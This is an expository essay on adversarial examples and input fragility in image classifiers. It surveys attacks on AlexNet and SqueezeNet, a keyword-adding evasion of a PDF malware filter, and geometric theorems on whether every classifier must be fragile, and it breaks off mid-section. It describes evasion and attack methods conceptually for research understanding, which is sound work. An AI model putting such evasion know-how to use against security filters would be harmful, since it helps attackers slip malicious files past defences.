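# Is the Fragility of High-Dimensional Learned Models Structural or an Implementation Artifact?

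## What input fragility is, and what "structural" could mean

Input fragility is the tendency of a machine-learned model to give a wrong answer when someone makes a very small, carefully chosen change to an input it handles correctly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Most work on the subject concerns image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures to assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a new picture. A classifier counts as fragile when most of the inputs it handles correctly, not just a few borderline ones, have an adversarial example close by.

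*Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) gives an example that a reader with the right software can repeat. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer neural network trained on over a million images, correctly labels a photograph of a golden retriever. An attack program with access to the network's internals computed a small change to the pixels. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "cabbage butterfly", another of its 1,000 categories. Higham made the picture with a demonstration script for a commercial toolbox, and his only significant edit was to change the target from "great white shark" to "cabbage butterfly".

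Researchers disagree about why learned models are fragile. Some have proved that for certain kinds of data every possible classifier must be fragile. Others attribute fragility to the resources that learning requires, to the way neural networks learn, or to particular parts of particular systems. "Structural" could refer to several of these explanations, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

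### The first reports

Two groups demonstrated the effect in 2013, from different directions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached it from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their main target was a filter that separates malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting about 100 keywords in each file. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. A linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted keyword counts and compares the total with a threshold, almost always let the malicious file through after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker without access to the filter could plan the attack nearly as well using a copy trained on 100 files. To illustrate the effect visually, they also altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", though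 the result only weakly resembled a 7.

In the PDF case, a "small" change is one that takes the attacker little effort. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the change could also be nearly invisible. They posed the attack as an optimisation problem, which was to find the smallest change to an image's pixels that makes the network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Solving this exactly is impractical for neural networks, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. They got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to output "ostrich" for a set of pictures it had labelled correctly before the change. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary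 digital image.

The researchers who discovered this were puzzled that a network could do well on new pictures yet fail on others that look identical to them. They suggested that adversarial examples might form extremely rare pockets that lie close to almost every ordinary picture, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on the real line. Geometry provides a simpler explanation.

### Images as points, and the two kinds of noise

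A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey 28-by-28 picture of a digit from MNIST, the collection both groups used, has 784 numbers. A 224-by-224 colour image, a common size for larger networks, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If each value runs from 0 to 1, all possible images fill a cube in that space. A classifier assigns a label to every point in the cube, including the vast majority that look like static, so it divides the cube into regions, one per label. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as such a partition, regardless of how it was built. An adversarial example is then a point close to the original image but on the wrong side of a boundary between regions.

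The direction of the step matters a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel to MNIST digits, which made them hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. A perturbation chosen to cause errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. In the 784-dimensional input space, the random noise has a length of about 28 and the chosen perturbation has a length of about 1.7.

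Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard calculated how large this gap should be in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). If the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image, the shortest step across it has length r. In d dimensions, a step of length 1 in a random direction moves only about 1/√d towards the boundary, so random noise must have a length of around r√d to cross it. The factor √d is 28 for 784 dimensions and about 388 for 150,528. Fawzi and colleagues also prove a similar relation for boundaries that do not curve too sharply, and their measurements on trained image networks agree with it closely.

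An image can sit very close to a boundary and ordinary noise will still almost never push it over, because the noise almost never points in the right direction. The puzzle can therefore be explained without hidden pockets. By the same calculation, if an attacker can search only a random subspace containing 1% of the dimensions, the factor falls to 10. An attack that is mostly random and only slightly optimized can therefore still succeed with a perturbation too small for people to notice.

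### Three definitions of an adversarial example

An adversarial example makes a model give a wrong answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature for deciding whether an answer is wrong. Below, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, h is the classifier and c is the truth.

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer differs from its own earlier answer.
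- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier's answer on the altered input is false of the altered input.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's answer differs from the correct label of the original.

The three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original input correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions approximately hold for an accurate image classifier and a change that no person can see. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

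The prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different results in theory, and much of the case for inevitable fragility is theoretical. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules over strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when five particular bits all equal 1, but a learning algorithm returns a rule that outputs 1 only when those five bits and 95 others all equal 1. (One standard algorithm, FIND-S, tends to return rules that are too long.) On a random string, the rule nearly always outputs 0, and changing its output to 1 takes about 50 flipped bits on average. The rule is therefore very robust by the prediction-change definition. But flipping two or three bits on average is enough to make the true label 1 while the rule still outputs 0, and this error makes the same rule fragile by the error-region definition.

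A perfect classifier has no error region, so under the error-region definition it cannot have adversarial examples at any distance. Under either of the other definitions it can, but only where the perturbation also changes the true label, because if h and c always agree, h(x′) can differ from h(x) only when c(x′) differs from c(x). A proof that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples therefore concerns perturbations large enough to change the true label. The proof alone does not establish whether a person would overlook such a perturbation.

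### How small is small

The literature measures the size of a perturbation in several ways. The ℓ2 size is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. Mean squared distortion is the squared ℓ2 size divided by the number of dimensions, so it measures the typical change per value rather than the total. The figures from Szegedy and colleagues are square roots of mean squared distortion. The table applies all of these measures to some simple perturbations, with values running from 0 to 1.

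| Perturbation | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Mean squared distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour image, 150,528 values: every value moves by one brightness step (1/255) | 1.5 | 0.004 | 0.000015 |
| Same image: a single value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0000066 |
| Same image: ℓ2 size of 10, spread evenly | 10 | 0.026 | 0.00066 |
| MNIST digit, 784 values: ℓ2 size of 10, spread evenly | 10 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

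Moving every value by one brightness step is the smallest uniform change an ordinary digital image can record. Its ℓ∞ size is tiny, but its ℓ2 size is larger than that of moving a single value from black to full brightness, which has the largest possible ℓ∞ size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this difference in a well-known attack, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved every input value of GoogLeNet, a large image network, by the equivalent of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, each in the direction that most increased the network's error. Each change was negligible on its own, but together they changed the label the network assigned.

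The lower half of the table matters for any claim about dimension. Shafahi and colleagues used an ℓ2 size of 10 for their illustrations on photographs, which is six or seven brightness steps per value. On an MNIST digit, the same ℓ2 size is about 91 steps per value, which severely damages the image. If mean squared distortion is held fixed instead, the ℓ2 size grows with the square root of the dimension. Images could therefore stay at the same ℓ2 distance from a boundary as resolution rises, while fragility measured by mean squared distortion gets worse.

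None of these distance measures matches what people see. Shafahi and colleagues show a picture of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after an attack limited in ℓ∞ size. The perturbation is clearly visible in the smooth sky. An attack that may change only a limited number of pixels can go unnoticed in the grass, where large changes to a few pixels do not stand out.

### Why a failed attack proves little

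Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation of a photograph, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that input. If an attack finds none, one may still exist. The definitions above concern only whether an adversarial example exists, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding an existing one may be computationally infeasible.

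The PDF experiments had already shown that a model can look robust because the attack on it is weak. Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in whichever direction most lowers the classifier's suspicion score. The attack mostly failed against neural networks, so they looked much more robust than the support vector machines. It failed because the score was almost flat over large regions, which left the attack with no slope to follow, and it stopped after a few steps or never started. When the researchers added a term that pulled the malicious file towards known harmless files, the attack again had a direction to follow, and evasion became far more successful against the same networks. The same problem later occurred in image classification and lasted longer there, with defences that hid the slope but left the fragility in place.

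A proof of robustness must cover every small perturbation, including those nobody has tested. One method, described by Szegedy and colleagues, is to compute the greatest factor by which each layer of a network can amplify a change in its input, then multiply these factors together. If the product is small enough, no small perturbation can change the label. For AlexNet, the factors for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 in the first to 11 in the fifth, and their product is about 790,000, which is far too large to guarantee robustness. This does not show that the network is fragile, because there may be no input that triggers the worst case in every layer at once. Prach and Lampert wrote in 2024 that it was still unknown how to train highly accurate classifiers with guaranteed robustness to small perturbations.

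### Four levels at which the cause could lie

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The last possibility is too broad, because it covers both exchanging one type of layer for another, which may take a week, and giving up gradient training, which would mean rebuilding most of the field. It is more useful to split this possibility in two and to group data and computation together as requirements of learning. The possible causes then lie in the task, in learning, in the method and in the implementation.

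A **task-level** cause is a property of the data and the allowed perturbation that makes every possible classifier fragile. If fragility has such a cause, no change in design or training can remove it, and people viewing the same images face the same limit. One accurate classifier that stays robust at the stated perturbation size would refute the claim for that task. Shafahi and colleagues argue at this level, deriving what they call "fundamental limits" from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set that fills half the space. Bubeck and colleagues count human vision as evidence against such an explanation, since people seem to classify images accurately and robustly.

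Fragility is **learning-level** if a robust classifier exists but finding it takes more data, parameters or computation than finding an accurate one. In that case, robust accuracy should improve steadily as those resources grow, but reach a high level long after accuracy on unaltered inputs does. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a case in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an amount of data that grows exponentially. They also report that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Bubeck and colleagues attribute the difficulty to computation instead. Their version is harder to test, because if the required computation grows exponentially with dimension, a tenfold increase might produce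 no visible gain.

**Method-level.** Fragility could also come from a broad way of learning, such as gradient training of neural networks, whatever the details. It should then persist when engineers change the architecture but fade when they change the learning method, even without vastly more data. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". Higham describes a related mathematical result that once a network's architecture is fixed, no way of training it can rule out both wrong answers and unstable ones. The title of that work, by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, states that stable networks do exist, so the problem does not lie in the task itself.

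An **implementation-level** cause is the narrowest kind: a replaceable detail, such as one type of layer, a preprocessing step, or the precision of the arithmetic. If fragility has such a cause, replacing that detail alone should remove it. This prediction is the easiest to test but also the easiest to misjudge, because a replacement that only flattens the gradient an attack was following can make that attack fail without removing the fragility. Anyone who claims to have fixed fragility by swapping a component therefore has to show that attacks designed for the new component also fail.

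The line between method and implementation is blurry. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed fragility to the nearly linear behaviour of common network units. Designers choose these units for ease of training, and for the same reason they tune more curved units to stay mostly in their nearly linear range. Replacing one unit with another, which looks like a change of implementation, can therefore leave the cause in place if the training method still depends on nearly linear behaviour.

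### What the either-or question leaves out

Calling fragility "structural" may mean that no classifier could avoid it (a task-level cause), that avoiding it takes too many resources (a learning-level cause), or that neural networks trained in the usual way will always have it (a method-level cause). Researchers have made each of these claims in terms that would justify the word. The three causes call for very different responses. A task-level cause leaves only changing the task or accepting the limit. A learning-level cause can be overcome with more resources, if enough can be obtained. A method-level cause requires a different way of learning, which might not need many resources. Only an implementation-level cause is clearly an "artifact", although a method-level cause is also one in the sense that people chose the method.

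The evidence is also less decisive than the list of predictions suggests, because several causes predict the same observation. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one network would fool another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks, two on one half and the third on the other. Perturbations made for the first network, enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, caused an error rate of 98% in a differently shaped network trained on the same half and 43% in the network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size caused under 3%. They concluded that the perturbations are "not a random artifact of learning", and the results rule out an accident of one training run. But all three networks learned by the same procedure, from the same kind of images, at the same modest scale, so we would expect this result from a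 task-level, a learning-level or a method-level cause.

Fragility may also have more than one cause. Any limit on robustness holds for a particular task and perturbation size, measured in a particular way. For example, a task-level limit might take effect for photographs only at an ℓ2 size of 50, while current networks already fail at 1. Something else would then have to explain the failures between 1 and 50. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, after extensive tests on images at many resolutions, call high input dimensionality "a fundamental factor" in adversarial examples, but they leave open whether its effect comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the architecture of the networks.

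## The argument that every classifier on spread-out data is fragile

The strongest case for a task-level cause comes from geometry. In 2018 several groups proved that when data are spread widely enough over a high-dimensional space, nearly every input lies close to one that the classifier labels differently or wrongly. Their theorems cover every possible classifier because the proofs assume nothing about layers, training or computation. The proofs do rely on assumptions about the data, so the strength of the argument depends on how well those assumptions hold.

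### Nearly everything is close to the equator

The points at distance 1 from the origin in n-dimensional space form a sphere, which for n = 3 is the surface of a globe. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. Any one coordinate can be treated as the height above an equator. On a globe, only 10% of the surface has a height between −0.1 and 0.1. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical height is about 0.018, and almost the whole sphere lies within that band. A sphere is the same in every direction, so this holds for every equator, however tilted.

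A classifier that labels the northern half "cat" and the southern half "truck" is therefore fragile, because nearly every point it labels "cat" sits just above the boundary. A different boundary can't fix this, as a theorem by the mathematician Paul Lévy shows. The ε-expansion of a region is the region plus every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. Lévy proved that any region covering at least half the sphere has an ε-expansion at least as large as that of a half sphere. Mathematicians call this kind of result an isoperimetric inequality.

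The ε-expansion of a half sphere covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface. For a fixed ε, the uncovered part shrinks exponentially as the dimension n grows, a phenomenon called concentration of measure on the sphere.

### The proof for the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues apply this to classification. Each class has a density over the sphere, which need not be uniform. Let V be the peak density of a class divided by the uniform density. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V = 1, and a class packed evenly into a thousandth of it has V = 1,000. They choose a class whose region covers at most half the sphere. Any classifier with two or more classes has one, since two regions cannot both cover more than half.

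1. Everything outside the chosen region covers at least half the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of that outside part covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. Call an input safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no point within ε of it gets another label. A safe input must lie inside the region and more than ε from the outside part. The safe inputs therefore all lie in what the expansion leaves uncovered, which is at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
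4. The density of the class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, so the share of the class that falls in this leftover area is at most V times its size.

A random member of the class is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

Some values show how strongly the result depends on n, ε and V:

| Dimensions n | Perturbation ε | Safe share of the class is at most | No guarantee once V exceeds about |
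| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.38·V | 2.6 |
| 3,072 | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷·V | 7 million |
| 3,072 | 0.01 | 0.54·V | 1.9 |
| 150,528 | 0.01 | 0.00034·V | 3,000 |

Every point on this sphere has length 1, so a change of ε = 0.1 is roughly a tenth of the image's length. For a picture of medium brightness, that is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly. People would notice the grain but still recognise the picture. At ε = 0.01 the change is little more than one step per value, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a picture the size of those in CIFAR-10. If a classifier labels a whole class correctly while assigning at most half the sphere to that class, V is at least 2, which is above the 1.9 in the table. A 224-by-224 colour image has enough dimensions for the theorem to give a useful guarantee even for this nearly invisible change, provided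 V is well below 3,000.

### How a class can escape the bound

In 3,072 dimensions, a class can easily have a peak density 7 million times the uniform density. One example is a class spread evenly over the part of the northern half of the sphere that lies more than 0.1 from the equator. On a globe, this region would be 90% of the northern half, but in 3,072 dimensions it is less than 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ of the sphere, so V exceeds 7 million. A classifier with its boundary at the equator labels this entire class correctly, and no member of the class has an adversarial example within 0.1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee at this V.

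The bound therefore may not establish fragility for localized distributions, which have nearly all their mass in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. If V stays bounded as n grows, nearly every input eventually becomes unsafe at any fixed ε. If V grows exponentially, it can cancel the exponential term. In the extreme case, a class lies on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and its peak density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening such a surface with a little random noise, which makes the density finite and allows the theorem to apply to the noisy data. But the density can still be so high that the theorem guarantees nothing.

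An empty guarantee does not imply that a robust classifier exists. In *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018) argue informally that classifiers can be fragile even when the data is confined to few dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that can answer "don't know". If it gave real labels only in small regions of the space and answered "don't know" everywhere else, an attacker might be unable to change one real label to another. But the attacker could still push inputs into the "don't know" region, which may itself be damaging.

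### The version for ordinary images

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere, and the isoperimetric problem is harder in a cube because the shape that expands least depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with Gaussian vectors, which are lists of independent random numbers drawn from the standard bell curve. They replace each number with the share of the bell curve to its left, which turns a Gaussian vector into a uniformly random point in the cube. This shortens every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Steps of length ε from a region of the cube therefore reach at least as large a share of points as steps of length 2.5ε from the matching region of Gaussian vectors, for which an exact isoperimetric inequality is known.

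Let U be the peak density of a class. The cube has volume 1, so the uniform density is 1 and U corresponds to V. For a class whose region fills at most half the cube, a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that this is a typo, and the proof in the original appendix does lead to −πε². At ε = 1 and U = 1, the correction raises the upper bound on the safe share of the class from 0.03% to 0.7%.

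Dimension still matters, though it no longer appears in this formula, because the same change per value has a larger ℓ2 size in a larger image. At one brightness step per value, the safe share for a 224-by-224 colour image is at most 0.007% times U. For an MNIST digit, the same change has an ℓ2 size of 0.11, which is too small for the formula to guarantee anything. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show the role of dimension explicitly by writing the bound in terms of mean squared distortion γ. The exponent becomes −πnγ, so if U stays bounded, the safe share shrinks toward zero as n grows for any fixed distortion per value.

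But U is very sensitive to the shape of the data. If a class fills a slightly smaller cube, with each side 0.01% shorter, U exceeds three million in 150,528 dimensions and the guarantee at one brightness step disappears. This happens partly because of the choice of space with which the data is compared. If all the classes together fill the smaller cube, the theorem can be applied inside it, and nearly the same guarantee returns. The guarantee failed for a better reason in the earlier sphere example, where a gap separated the class from the half of the sphere with the other label.

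### Why the ℓ∞ bound is weak

For ℓ∞ perturbations on the cube, the theorem gives the same formula as for ℓ2, except that ε is the largest change to any one value. An ℓ∞ size of 1 lets an attacker replace the whole picture. A more realistic limit is 8 brightness steps, or 0.03, and at that size the formula gives a value below zero even for uniform data.

A classifier that uses only one pixel shows why no proof covering all classifiers could give a much stronger ℓ∞ bound. Suppose it labels an image "cat" when that pixel is brighter than 0.5 and "truck" otherwise. An attacker allowed an ℓ2 change of 0.5 can always change the label by applying the full change to that pixel. An attacker limited to an ℓ∞ change of 0.03 succeeds only if the pixel was already within 0.03 of the threshold, which happens for about 6% of uniformly random images. Adding more pixels doesn't help the attacker, because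 the classifier doesn't use them. Shafahi and colleagues likewise conclude that their ℓ∞ bound is weak because of the cube itself, not because their proof is loose.

Having many classes strengthens the result somewhat. With 1,000 classes, at least one must have a region covering no more than a thousandth of the cube, and small regions have proportionally more of their volume near the boundary. If a class evenly fills a region of exactly that size, the sharper form of the bound guarantees an adversarial example within 8 brightness steps for about 23% of the class. The classifier would be fragile if this held for most inputs, and 23% falls short of that.

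The theorem is stronger for attacks that can change only some of the values, but by any amount. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the share of a class that withstands every change to k values is at most 2U·exp(−k²/n). For 224-by-224 colour images, if U is 1, at most 4% of the class withstands an attacker who can change 776 of the 150,528 values, about half a percent.

### Images from a smooth generator

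Bounds based on density give no guarantee when images occupy a negligible part of the cube. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replaced the density condition with the assumption that a generator produces each image from a latent vector, a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. Many image generators work this way, often with d around 100, far less than the number of pixel values.

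Their main condition is that the generator be smooth, so that a small change to the latent vector produces only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t for some constant L. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, the share of images with a differently labelled image within distance η is at least

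1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2).

The proof works as it does for the sphere, but in the latent space. Each label corresponds to a region of latent vectors, and by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a latent step of length 2 can move most vectors into a region with a different label. The smoothness condition then limits the change in the image to 2L. Substituting η = 2L gives a share of about 83%. A typical latent vector has length about √d. If the generator roughly preserves lengths and L is 1, a perturbation of 2L is therefore about a fifth of the image's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

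The generator bound applies even to some data that the density bounds don't cover. Images built smoothly from 100 numbers have zero volume in a 3,072-dimensional cube, so U is infinite. But smoothness is a strong requirement. Suppose half of all images show cats and half show dogs, and every cat image differs from every dog image by at least a distance D. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial example closer than D among the generated images. The theorem places one within 2L of most images, so L must be at least D/2. A generator for well-separated classes must therefore change its output steeply somewhere, which weakens the bound. Fawzi and colleagues give generators that use a separate function for each class as an example of non-smooth ones.

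The theorem concerns altered images that the generator could itself have produced. An attacker who can alter pixels freely may fool the classifier with a smaller change, but it need not be much smaller. Fawzi and colleagues show that any classifier can be modified to find the generated image nearest to its input and label that image instead. The modified classifier withstands any change less than half the size of the smallest change that would turn one generated image into another that fools it.

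They also use properties of the task to explain why one perturbation can fool several networks. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of generated images, the share of images guaranteed to have a perturbation that fools both is only 2 percentage points lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier. This result requires the usual conditions and a slightly stricter limit on how many images each label covers.

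#### How close the limit comes to real networks

Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with real networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a generator with 100 latent variables and estimated its smoothness. From this they calculated that at least a quarter of the images have an adversarial example within a distance of 10% of the image's length, whatever the classifier. The corresponding distance for a Wide ResNet, an accurate network, was 0.02%. Adversarial training raised it to 0.2% but also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 3.9% to 16%.

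The limit is thus about 500 times the perturbation that fools the ordinary network and 50 times the one that fools the adversarially trained network. A limit at 10% cannot explain why the ordinary network fails at 0.02%. The true limit may be lower, since Fawzi and colleagues consider their estimate of smoothness conservative. When they measured perturbations in the latent space, which removes smoothness from the calculation, the limit was only four to six times the measured values.

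Part of the remaining difference may come from the shape of the boundaries. The theorem describes the most robust case, in which a flat boundary divides the latent space. Fawzi and colleagues compare this with a classifier that divides the space like a checkerboard. With 100 latent numbers, a latent step of 0.05 is enough to cross a flat boundary through the middle of the space for only 4% of images, but it is enough to reach another checkerboard square for at least 99%. A network with an unnecessarily complicated boundary can therefore be far more fragile than the task requires.

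### Any concentrated space, any imperfect classifier

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that the argument requires only a distance between inputs and a probability distribution that concentrates with respect to that distance, not a sphere, a cube or a generator. The paper defines a concentration function, α(b), as the largest probability that can lie farther than b from any set containing at least half the probability. A space is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even for small b.

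Their theorem uses the error-region definition, under which an adversarial example is an altered input whose own true label the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier is wrong on a share of ordinary inputs larger than α(b). The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose, for contradiction, that at least half of all inputs lay farther than b from every error. Those inputs would then contain half the probability, so all but α(b) of the space would lie within b of them. The errors take up more than α(b), so at least one error would have to lie within b of those inputs, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within b of an error.
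2. The errors and everything within b of them now contain more than half the probability. By the definition of α, a further step of length b₂ reaches all but α(b₂) of the space.

In many well-known spaces, α falls so fast that a classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, has errors within a distance proportional to 1/√n of nearly every input, when distances are scaled so that a typical one is about 1. This distance grows as the error rate falls. Mahloujifar and colleagues' examples include the sphere, the cube, Gaussian vectors and the set of all orderings of n items. They also include sequences of n independent entries, whatever the distribution of each entry. For these sequences, changing a number of entries proportional to √n is enough to reach an error from nearly every input.

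Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so pixels are not independent and this last result does not apply directly to photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues left whether images form a concentrated space to future work. They also give a version of their theorem about changing a classifier's prediction. It does not require the classifier to make any errors initially, only that it does not give nearly all inputs the same label, but the new prediction may be correct.

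### The assumptions compared

The theorems differ in what they require of the data and the classifier, and in what they count as an adversarial example:

| | Shafahi and colleagues | Fawzi and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the inputs lie | Unit sphere, or cube of values from 0 to 1 | Among the outputs of a generator fed with Gaussian numbers | Any space with a distance and a probability distribution |
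| Condition on the data | Peak density of the class is not exponentially large | Generator is smooth and has many latent numbers | Distribution is concentrated |
| Condition on the classifier | Region for the class covers at most half the space | In the simple form, no label covers more than half the images | Error rate exceeds α(b) |
| Adversarial example | Label differs from the original's class | Label differs from the classifier's earlier answer | Label is false of the altered input |
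| Perturbation size | ℓ2, ℓ∞ (weak on the cube) or number of values changed | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | Any distance under which the data concentrate |
| Covers a perfect classifier | Yes | Yes | No, in the main version |

Fawzi and colleagues also apply their theorem to human vision. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very many latent variables, tiny perturbations would fool human observers on any labelling task. If people resist such perturbations, natural images cannot have come from such a generator. The theorems alone do not establish which is the case.

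### "Ill-posed"

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question. Every classification problem has a limit on how robust any classifier can be, but that limit depends on the data, on how perturbations are measured and on how large the attacker may make them. They add that nobody can calculate the limit for a real dataset, because nobody can know the exact distribution of real images.

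After experiments with artificially enlarged MNIST digits, Shafahi and colleagues came to regard the distribution of the data as more important than the number of pixels. The peak density U reaches its lowest possible value, 1, only when pixels are uniform and uncorrelated, which would look like static. Real images are more localized than that. For complex images in high dimensions, they still suspect that the limits "may be far worse than our intuition tells us".

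## The argument that a tiny error rate is enough

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that in a concentrated space, even a small error rate puts an error close to almost every input. If this happens in practice, we need to explain why accurate networks still make any errors at all. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task for which they knew the correct label of every input.

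### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data are random points on two spheres with the same centre in 500-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere each point is on. One line of code could do this by comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, half from each sphere.

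They then attacked the network. After every step, the attack pulled the point back onto its own sphere, so the true label stayed the same and any change in the network's answer was an error. Without this constraint, the attack could have moved a point 0.3 outwards from the inner sphere to the outer one, which would have changed the true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair were 1.25 apart. Errors were so rare that 20 million random tests found none, yet a typical point was much closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

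This result contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie outside the region the data come from, which several defences relied on. The result also depends on dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack eventually stopped finding errors, although some may have remained.

### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. Let p be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier labels correctly, and let Φ⁻¹(p) be the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of the bell curve lies below. In n dimensions, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. The proof goes as follows:

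1. By the isoperimetric inequality, errors covering a fixed share of the sphere are farthest away on average when they form a single cap, meaning everything above a certain height.
2. The height of a random point follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A cap that covers a share 1 − p of the sphere therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.
3. A typical point lies near the equator, at height zero, so its distance to the cap is also about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

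"Of order" allows for an unknown constant factor. Gilmer and colleagues sampled a million points, measured their average distance to actual caps, and found that the factor was close to 1.

For n = 500, √n is about 22.4. If a classifier has an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the mean distance to its errors is at most about 0.10. If it makes one error in ten million, Φ⁻¹(p) is 5.2 and the limit is about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit.

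The network's measured distance of 0.18 is below the theorem's limit of 0.23 for one error in ten million, so its errors were closer than the theorem requires. The true gap could be larger, because an attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, and a test on 20 million points is too small to show how far below one in ten million the error rate lies. If the rate were one in 10²⁰, the limit would be about 0.4.

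The match was better for networks that made enough errors for their error rate to be measured. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At every stage of training where they could measure the error rate, the mean distance was close to the theoretical limit. On this task, the design of the network hardly affected fragility once the error rate was fixed. The task thus determines how much fragility a given error rate produces, but something else must cause the errors, because a perfect classifier exists.

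### Where the last errors come from

One of the three designs allowed Gilmer and colleagues to see the errors directly. Their quadratic network squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the results. After a suitable rotation of the input, its decision boundary is the set of points where

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

This is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by a different amount along each of 500 axes. It separates the two spheres perfectly if and only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and one below 0.59 causes errors on the outer sphere.

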